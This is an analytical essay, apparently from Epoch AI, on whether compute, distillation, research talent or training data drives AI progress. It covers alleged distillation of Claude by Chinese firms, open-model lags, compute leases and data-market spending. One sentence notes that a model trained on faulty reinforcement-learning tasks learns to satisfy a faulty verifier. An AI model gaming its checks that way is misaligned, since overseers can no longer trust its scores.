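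Evidence on general ability is weaker. The American model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models may also have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, and GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to GPT-5 mini's 146. But OpenAI, unlike its followers, can train on its own models' full output probabilities, and its mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

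Distillation also can't provide everything a reasoning model needs. Lambert argues that a developer usually has to run large-scale reinforcement learning too, so that the model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Distillation is still the only one of the three methods that clearly favours followers, because only they have a better model to learn from.

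### The accusations against Chinese companies

Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The table converts the alleged exchanges to tokens assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure Lambert suggested.

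| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | 288 billion |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, as the American think tank SCSP notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic says distillation is legitimate when a company uses its own models, but it objects to competitors taking capabilities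 without permission.

If the counts are right, three of the companies collected far more text than the 4 billion tokens used in the R1 experiment, while DeepSeek collected less. The volumes are also a poor guide to which company has the best model. MiniMax's alleged total is 87 times DeepSeek's, yet MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost the same ECI score. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic could count only what it detected on Claude. Some researchers have looked for phrases that one model has picked up from another, and their results suggest DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models and later Google's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this kind of evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

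Opinions differ widely on how much of followers' progress comes from distillation. In a joint report from November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Lambert thinks K3 disproves this, and that distillation contributed to the model "at most to a relatively small degree". The timing supports him in part. Moonshot can't have learned much from Claude Fable 5, which K3 nearly matched. Fable 5 was only five weeks old when K3 came out, and Anthropic had disabled it worldwide for some of that time because of US government restrictions. Earlier Claude models could still have helped, and SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't show how much of a company's progress is its own and how much came from distillation.

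Anthropic argues that its accusations strengthen the case for export controls, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. But imitating written answers takes very little compute, as the R1 example shows. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to produce huge numbers of attempts on its developer's chips. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers during that kind of training.

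The delay to GLM-5.5 is the most direct sign that distillation matters, because better defences against it wouldn't slow a company that gained nothing from it. But the only evidence comes from one anonymous source in The Business Times. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets this model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, Zhipu made up for some of the delay by improving its own methods.

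### How far behind the followers are

Followers' lag behind the leaders measures how well all these methods have worked together. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, between January and May 2026. The average had been three months in October 2025. In Epoch AI's data to the end of 2025, Chinese models' lag since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. The open-weight figure is lower partly because it covers a different period and uses the best open model from any country.

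China's lag narrowed, then widened again. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's chart that China trailed by about 26 ECI points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 in November 2025.

Tests with unpublished questions show longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to reach a target and the first open one. R1, for example, passed several targets 4.3 months after a preview version of o1 had. In the spring of 2026, the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag had been growing since R1.

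The most likely reason open models lag further on private tests is that their developers tune them more closely to public ones, whether or not they mean to. Two other problems could exaggerate this lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform worse. OpenAI also funded one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Even so, the authors suspect that the lag is even longer in everyday work.

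The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a similar pattern when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on a set CAISI had fixed in advance, where it performed much like GPT-5. V4-Pro nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one test, but it scored only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages.

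The measured lag also depends on which open-weight model is compared. V4-Pro was roughly level with GPT-5 on the ECI, at 149 to 150, which matches CAISI's finding. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the better open-weight model, had scored 152 a few days earlier in the same month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind. This is a backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level, and it can turn out longer. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159, and nobody could yet know how long open models would take to match it.

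K3 shortened the lag again. Lambert put it at three to five months, down from the six to nine that people had been debating. ECI scores suggest a similar lag: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached about K3's score in March 2026, a little over four months before K3, although the two scores come from different versions of the index. K3 may not have been a sudden leap, since thezvi notes that its preliminary score was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. Tests of particular skills have since shown longer lags for open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cybersecurity.

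### A tenfold gap and a seven-month lag

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can stay within months of the leader without ever catching up, so lags this short don't show that compute no longer matters much.

Suppose both companies' compute grows by a factor c each year, both have the same software, and software progress is a factor r each year. Each company's effective compute then grows by a factor of c · r. If the leader has g times the follower's compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, when its own growth has made up the difference:

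(c · r)^T = g, so T = ln g / ln(c · r)

For a tenfold gap, if compute grows fourfold a year and software improves tenfold a year, the lag T is ln 10 / ln 40, or 0.62 years (about 7.5 months). If software improves only threefold a year, the lag is ln 10 / ln 12, or about 11 months. The table shows the lag for other gaps, with compute always growing fourfold a year.

| Leader's advantage in compute | No software progress | Software improves 3× a year | Software improves 10× a year |
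|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.5 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 10-fold | 20 months | 11 months | 7.5 months |
| 100-fold | 40 months | 22 months | 15 months |

Faster software progress shortens the follower's lag, even though both companies benefit from it equally. The follower reaches each capability sooner, but by then the leader has advanced further and still has ten times as much compute. So compute can decide who leads even when the lag is short.

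Distillation would reduce the lag in this model by giving the follower extra efficiency that the leader doesn't get. If it shrank a tenfold gap to the equivalent of a threefold one, the lag would fall from 7.5 months to 3.6, or from 11 to 5.3. Late access to new methods would increase the lag. If software improved tenfold a year, a follower that got every new method three months late would be about 9.4 months behind instead of 7.5.

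The observed lags fit a compute gap of about tenfold, but a smaller gap combined with slower access to new methods could produce the same delay. Budgets may also overstate the gap in training compute. Lambert notes that Chinese companies have had fewer users to serve, so they could devote a larger share of their chips to training, although demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

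The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of tighter export controls. If strict enforcement doubled the American lead in compute, as Rhodium Group estimates, the lag would eventually grow by ln 2 / ln(c · r) years, or about 2 to 3.5 months, depending on which of the two rates of software progress is used. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months as chip controls and defences against distillation take effect together.

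### If the leaders keep their best models to themselves

These lags compare only released models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have far more powerful unreleased models. Many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be released safely, and both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. If a leader's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, a follower that seems seven months behind is actually thirteen months behind.

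Withholding a model also prevents followers from training on its answers. Anthropic alleges that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If distillation had been reducing a tenfold gap to a threefold one, losing it completely would roughly double the lag in the table, even with no change in who owns the chips. In practice followers would lose only part of the benefit, because they could still learn from older public models and from one another's open-weight models, including K3.

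Secrecy would do less to stop followers from reproducing methods. Every other developer learned that proving the Riemann hypothesis with AI help was possible from the news that an unreleased Claude model had helped to do it. Meanwhile, the leaders could use their strongest models in their own research. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same, though in its April 2026 essay it considered the effect still modest.

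The leaders have reasons not to withhold everything. They would lose revenue unless they could sell some of the benefit without giving customers the model itself. Mills describes how they could do this by offering products for business, science and mathematics. Anthropic also told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

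Some employees want the companies to stop training new models, which would have the opposite effect on the race. If the leaders stopped and their followers didn't, a follower with a tenth of the compute would reach the leaders' level in 7.5 months at the faster rate of software progress, or 11 months at the slower one. It would probably take longer, because followers get some of their software progress from the leaders and would have to make more of it themselves.

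## Are skilled researchers scarcer than chips?

A follower that lost access to the leaders' models would depend more on its own researchers. Much of what good researchers know is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Researchers can read about a new design in an afternoon, but a company can only get tacit knowledge by hiring people who have it or letting its own staff learn by trial and error.

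In AI, some of this knowledge is about running large clusters of chips. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so one slow connection can leave thousands of them waiting. SpaceX had this kind of trouble with Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away and ran into delays on the links. Ageing network equipment and a mix of Nvidia chip generations added to the problems.

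Engineers also need experience to diagnose a training run that goes wrong. If the loss suddenly jumps, the cause may be a faulty chip, a corrupt batch of data or a badly chosen setting, and each needs a different remedy. On 100,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, a day of wrong guesses costs $4.8 million.

Choosing which experiments to run may be the most valuable skill, because researchers have more ideas than they can test and many that work on small models fail on large ones. A team whose ideas work 20% of the time gets as many successes from 1,000 chips as a team whose ideas work 10% of the time gets from 2,000. But researchers also need compute to develop this skill, because they learn which small-scale results are misleading by repeating some of them at large scale. Engineers need it too, since they can't learn to run 100,000 chips by working on a cluster of 100.

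### Chips to spare at SpaceX

SpaceX is the usual example of a company with plenty of chips and a weaker model. Elon Musk founded its AI division as xAI in 2023, and it built the Colossus 1 supercomputer in 122 days. On 10 November 2026 Musk said his unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He said Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

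This comparison is weaker evidence for the importance of talent than it looks, because xAI had fewer chips than its main rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Grok has also caught up at times. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis's index of multi-step tasks.

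SpaceX rents out chips even though its own models are behind. In May 2026 it leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX would have had good reason to refuse if its own researchers had been short of chips.

People have explained the lease in several ways. Musk said that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. According to Bloomberg, SpaceX couldn't get the site to work well for Grok, which would make know-how at least part of the problem. An opinion column, Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026), blames weak demand and says Grok was using only 11% of the site's computing power. If so, SpaceX lacked customers as well as expertise.

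Musk's messages to his staff support the idea that SpaceX's researchers were getting less out of their chips than rivals were. 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Musk told employees the company trailed Anthropic and OpenAI, and would earn more by renting chips to competitors than by using them all for its own products. In August he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete".

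Yet the chips were in use. Musk made some engineers justify in the chat each week how they used chips, and warned that anyone who wasted them might lose their job. He also pressed technical staff to focus more on revenue per chip than on benchmark scores, according to *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). Once SpaceX could rent out any chip for a high price, its researchers had to compete with Anthropic's and Google's for SpaceX's own chips. The company also needed the income because it had listed its shares in June and had to show investors that it could make a profit.

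### Not enough chips at Anthropic

Anthropic was short of chips. Demand for its programming tool, Claude Code, surprised the company in 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company responded by limiting how much customers could use. When it announced the SpaceX lease, Anthropic doubled paying subscribers' five-hour limits on Claude Code.

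Customers therefore benefited first, and the lease doesn't prove that Anthropic's researchers were waiting for chips. But researchers and customers share the same supply of chips, and a chip that is serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time.

Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more capacity. Its filings list agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion and running until 2029, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December 2026, according to the same report. That is $37 billion a year, more than five times what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Musk thinks Anthropic could ask for another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). For comparison, Colossus 1 provides a little over 0.3 gigawatts.

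Prices also point to a shortage of chips. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, yet the price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. That is well above the roughly $7 an hour it costs to rent a Blackwell B300, although Google's contract may cover services that an ordinary rental doesn't.

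The lease gives SpaceX some power over Anthropic even though Anthropic has the better models. Once the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk on the original agreement: "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX could look for another tenant, or use the chips itself if Grok improved. Anthropic would then have three months to replace the chips in an already tight market.

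### Buying researchers

Meta already had chips in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and personally delivered soup to some of them. He also promised that their new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, would have "industry-leading levels of compute", so he evidently thought that money alone might not persuade them. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, Epoch AI estimates, though perhaps half of it had been running the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

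The spending did not quickly put Meta in front. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described it as spending heavily to catch up. In July, Fortune (2026) cited reports that Meta was in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years. One possible reason Meta remained behind is that some tacit knowledge is shared across a team. A researcher who leaves OpenAI brings experience, but not the colleagues, internal software and records of failed experiments that made that experience useful.

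Anthropic is a better example of what talent can do. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, and it reportedly spent a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. Skill may have made up for OpenAI spending about two and a half times as much, although Anthropic was also catching up in compute. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9.

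Larger gaps in compute have been harder to overcome. DeepSeek and Moonshot also have gifted researchers but much less compute, and they have stayed within months of the frontier without leading it. Epoch AI thinks the companies with the most compute probably have the best researchers too, partly because they can pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. After adjusting for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Epoch AI guesses that pay is one reason the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

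Even $350,000 is small next to the cost of compute. It would rent 20 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. At that rate, the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 would have paid about 46,000 junior researchers. OpenAI presumably didn't think hiring them would be worth more than the chips. Companies compete hardest for the few people who have already trained frontier models, and the supply of those people grows slowly because few companies can offer that experience.

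Epoch AI found that experiments take most of the compute at AI companies, which gives researchers a reason to prefer companies with many chips. Still, some researchers leave rich companies for poorer ones, for example OpenAI for the French start-up Mistral AI. Others go the opposite way, especially from universities to industry. The companies with the most compute also tend to pay the most, so no one can tell from these moves how much of the attraction is the chips.

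### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute when σ is above 1, perhaps by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits overall progress.

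Whitfill and Wu build this into a standard equation for research effort F:

F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. The table shows how much F grows when a company adds labour but no compute, with γ set to one half for illustration.

| Elasticity σ | Effect of 10 times the labour | Effect of 1,000 times the labour |
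|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the research effort | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, adding any number of researchers can at most double the effort. An elasticity of zero describes the imaginary laboratories in the opening section, where each researcher could use at most 2,000 chips.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how the four companies in their data changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more compute per employee that it took a growing share of their spending, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. This version of the calculation gives a σ of 2.58.

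In another version, they counted experiments near the size of the frontier model instead of raw operations. If the price of an operation falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much as before. Measured this way, research compute became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as though labour couldn't replace it. The estimate of σ is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity can't be negative, so the simplest interpretation is that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

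Both results are open to doubt. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the version that uses raw compute than for the one that accounts for the size of training runs. But if the raw compute version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

The version with frontier experiments depends on a rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant over time. It also means that when the calculation holds training compute fixed, research compute is fixed too, and only the number of staff can vary. If the true ratio changed over the years, this estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's finding that experiments now take most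 of the compute is a reason to suspect that the ratio did change.

Both versions use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The equation also ignores differences in skill between researchers, which are much of what companies pay for.

The SpaceX lease fits a low elasticity somewhat better than a high one. If chips and researchers could easily replace each other, a chip would be worth nearly as much to a weak research team as to a strong one, and SpaceX would have had less reason to rent its chips to Anthropic. But Anthropic also wanted the chips to serve its customers, so the price it paid reflects more than their value in research.

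### When compute buys researchers

The distinction between talent and compute starts to break down when AI systems do research themselves. Whitfill and Wu describe the total research labour L available to a company that has an AI system as good as a human researcher:

L = H + A · K / c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute the company has for running the AI system, A is the efficiency of its algorithms, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when A is 1. More chips or better algorithms then let the company run more AI researchers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an early example of AI helping with such work. In 2025 it found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%.

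A company short of talent could then make up for it with chips, but only if it had a good enough model. SpaceX could run AI researchers on all of Colossus 2 and still be behind in talent if Anthropic kept a better model for its own use. SpaceX might also struggle to choose which of the AI researchers' ideas to test.

Abundant AI labour would make σ even more important. If σ is well below 1, the supply of chips for experiments would limit progress. If σ is well above 1, AI researchers could improve the algorithms, letting the company run more AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. Whitfill and Wu think this self-sustaining acceleration is plausible only if σ is at least about 1. With a lower σ, new ideas would have to become easier to find as algorithms improved, which they think is fairly unlikely. Epoch AI expects compute to be a strong bottleneck but doesn't rule out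 the acceleration.

Compute becomes more valuable in both cases, because it supplies the labour when σ is high and the experiments that the labour needs when σ is low.

People could still be the bottleneck for a while. Tadepalli models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI improves, that share shrinks, but the remaining human tasks slow down the rest. If AI did 90% of the tasks, and all tasks were equally large and necessary, the human researchers could all move to the other 10%. Research would then go at most ten times as fast, however many chips worked on the AI's share. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and that need could lower the limit further.

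Tasks that depend on tacit knowledge may be among the last to be automated, because language models learn so much from what people have written down. But an AI system could also pick up tacit knowledge through practice, as people do, by running thousands of experiments, and it would need chips to run them.

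## Can better data replace compute?

Companies also pay skilled people to turn some of what they know into training data, such as worked examples and marking criteria. Good data can make up for a shortage of chips, but training on it still takes chips. At six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as much text would take twice as much compute, so a huge archive is of little use to a company that can't afford to train on it. But if the model could learn as much from 10 trillion well-chosen tokens, the run would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original amount.

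### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that savings of this kind make up a large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He considers their designs practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better, and he thinks matching it with Llama 2's kind of data would take vastly more compute. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, while Qwen3's also included enormous numbers of artificial maths problems, programs and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks.

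Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of this experiment, using one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. Making both changes was equivalent to only about 15 times the compute, far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the separate gains, so the gains seem to overlap.

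This supports Millidge, but only for training runs about a ten-millionth the size of a 10^26 FLOP run. The team also points out that many improvements in model design matter because they keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't show.

Epoch AI finds Millidge's explanation plausible. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if software had improved tenfold every year, V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Its design doesn't look different enough to explain that. Distillation and synthetic data, meaning text that models write, could explain more of it. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. Training compute estimates usually leave out the teacher's compute, so the whole saving looks like software progress.

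Epoch AI also objects that several studies try to exclude models that learned from distilled or synthetic data, yet still find very fast progress. For instance, leaving such models out barely changed the 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues. The exclusions are probably incomplete, because developers rarely publish everything that went into a model, and they don't remove the benefits of better filtering. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that synthetic data is the main cause of progress than against the claim that better data in general is. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is harder for Millidge to explain, because it is based on how well models predict ordinary text, and practice exam questions should help little with that.

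### Choosing the text

The 2019 collection in the experiment, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier rates as likely to improve a model. Much of the gain came from this kind of filtering.

Filtering helps large training runs less, partly because strict standards leave too little text. A run of 15 trillion tokens, for example, would have to go through OpenWebText nearly 1,700 times. Models learn less from many passes over the same pages than from a larger collection of lower average quality. Filtering also works on a fixed stock of human writing, so developers can't keep improving their data this way forever.

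The mixture of subjects matters too. The Pile, a collection from 22 sources, includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. It did much worse than OpenWebText in the experiment, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions about the kind of English found on web pages. A programming test might have reversed the result. The same dataset can therefore save a lot of compute for one purpose and none for another.

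In a more dramatic example from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The report attributes this solely to pruning, deduplicating and curating the training data, which is too strong a claim because distillation was also part of the Olmo 3 recipe.

### Training environments

Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data, called environments. An environment gives the model a task, a simulated place to do it (such as a copy of a shopping website), and a verifier that scores the result. Verifiers are easy to write for software, because a computer can run the program and check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

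AI companies pay professionals to create training data. 凤凰网 describes a project at Mercor, an American company that recruits specialists for AI developers, in which several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, ideal answers, and detailed checklists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that AI companies also outsource much of the work of copying websites, because it is slow, routine programming.

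Skills learned in an environment can carry over to other work. Surge AI, another data supplier, built a simulated customer-support organisation called CoreCraft. AI Engineer reports that training in it improved a model's results on unfamiliar tasks and outside benchmarks, although Surge did this research on its own product.

Good verifiers are hard to make. OpenAI stopped using the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 problems found serious faults in 59.4% of them, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A model trained on faulty tasks learns to satisfy a faulty verifier. Developers have started testing whether the data they buy improves their models, and have blacklisted some suppliers.

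Training a model in a reinforcement learning environment increases the demand for chips, because every attempt at a task takes inference compute. Some customers may instead use environments to produce good solutions for a model to imitate, which takes less compute, but one founder told Epoch AI that suppliers can't easily tell which customers do this. A company can do little with a better environment unless it has chips, even though the environment makes each chip more productive.

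### What developers spend

AI companies spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, according to rough estimates from investors and industry insiders cited in *Feeding the machine*. About five companies accounted for most of that spending. The best-known suppliers received only a fraction of the total, so either many other suppliers share the market or the estimate is too high.

Surge AI had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025 (Moreau, 2026, *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*). Sacra's *Surge AI* had estimated an annualised $1.2 billion for 2024, so growth was modest. Mercor has grown much faster, from an annualised $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026, by Sacra's estimates. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*).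 Mercor passes most of its revenue on to the specialists and keeps $600 million to $800 million of the $2 billion, according to calculations in The Next Web's *A 23-year-old's AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*.

Individual data purchases can be expensive. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At $2 an hour, $400 would rent an H100 for 200 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly pay more than $1 million for a single environment, according to tomwong001's *The data industry is still immature*. At the same rental rate, $1 million would rent about 230 H100s for 90 days.

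Compute still costs far more in total than data. OpenAI alone reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion that year, including $6.8 billion on compute for research, training and inference. That leaves $2.9 billion for data, staff and everything else, so Anthropic spent at most 43 cents on data for every dollar it spent on compute. Lower spending doesn't prove that data matters less, because a company may already have bought all the good data on offer, and more could still be very valuable.

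### Data that others can't get

Data gives a company a lasting advantage only if its rivals can't obtain something equivalent. Specialist judgement is the easiest kind of data to obtain, because lawyers and doctors can work for anyone. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer companies such as Thinking Machines. Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the industry's largest suppliers, but Meta's rivals could still buy from Surge and Mercor.

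Chinese developers buy from American suppliers too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more Chinese customers, according to The Information. Specialists are also cheaper in China. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for a task that can take hours. Chinese companies could therefore catch up more easily in expert data than in chips, although tomwong001 says they often find suppliers' work poor and prefer to build environments themselves.

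The owner of an archive of books, journals or company records can license it to only one developer. But the owner can usually license it to several, so a developer who wants exclusive access may have to pay more than all the other bidders combined.

Data on user interactions is harder to buy, since only the company that runs a service sees everything its users do. Conversations show what people want from a model, but often don't show whether its answer was right. Records of AI agents are more informative. A coding agent's record can include every step it took, the errors it made, and whether the customer kept the result. A company with a popular agent collects such records by running it, and can train on them if its customers allow it.

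Developers seem to value this material, judging by its price. In China, a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500), according to 虎嗅网. When the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend advised him to sell his data instead.

Companies with few chips can buy some of these records, but they will struggle to produce as many themselves as companies with more chips. An agent uses inference compute at every step, so a developer that turns customers away for lack of chips also misses out on the records of their work. When Moonshot paused new subscriptions to K3, for example, it presumably gave up data as well as revenue.

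Data is also easier to steal than chips, because a thief only has to copy it. Mercor suffered a four-terabyte data breach in 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

### Turning compute into data

A developer that can't buy enough data can use a model to produce it. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, compared with 6 for training on it, because the model doesn't have to adjust its parameters. Suppose a teacher with M active parameters writes the text, the developer keeps a share k of it, and a student with N active parameters trains once on what remains. Then

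generation compute / training compute = M / (3 · k · N)

If the teacher model is the same size as the model being trained and the developer keeps all the text it generates, generation takes a third as much compute as training. If the teacher is ten times larger and the developer keeps one token in ten, generation takes 33 times as much compute as training. Selecting carefully from a strong teacher's output can therefore use far more compute than the training run.

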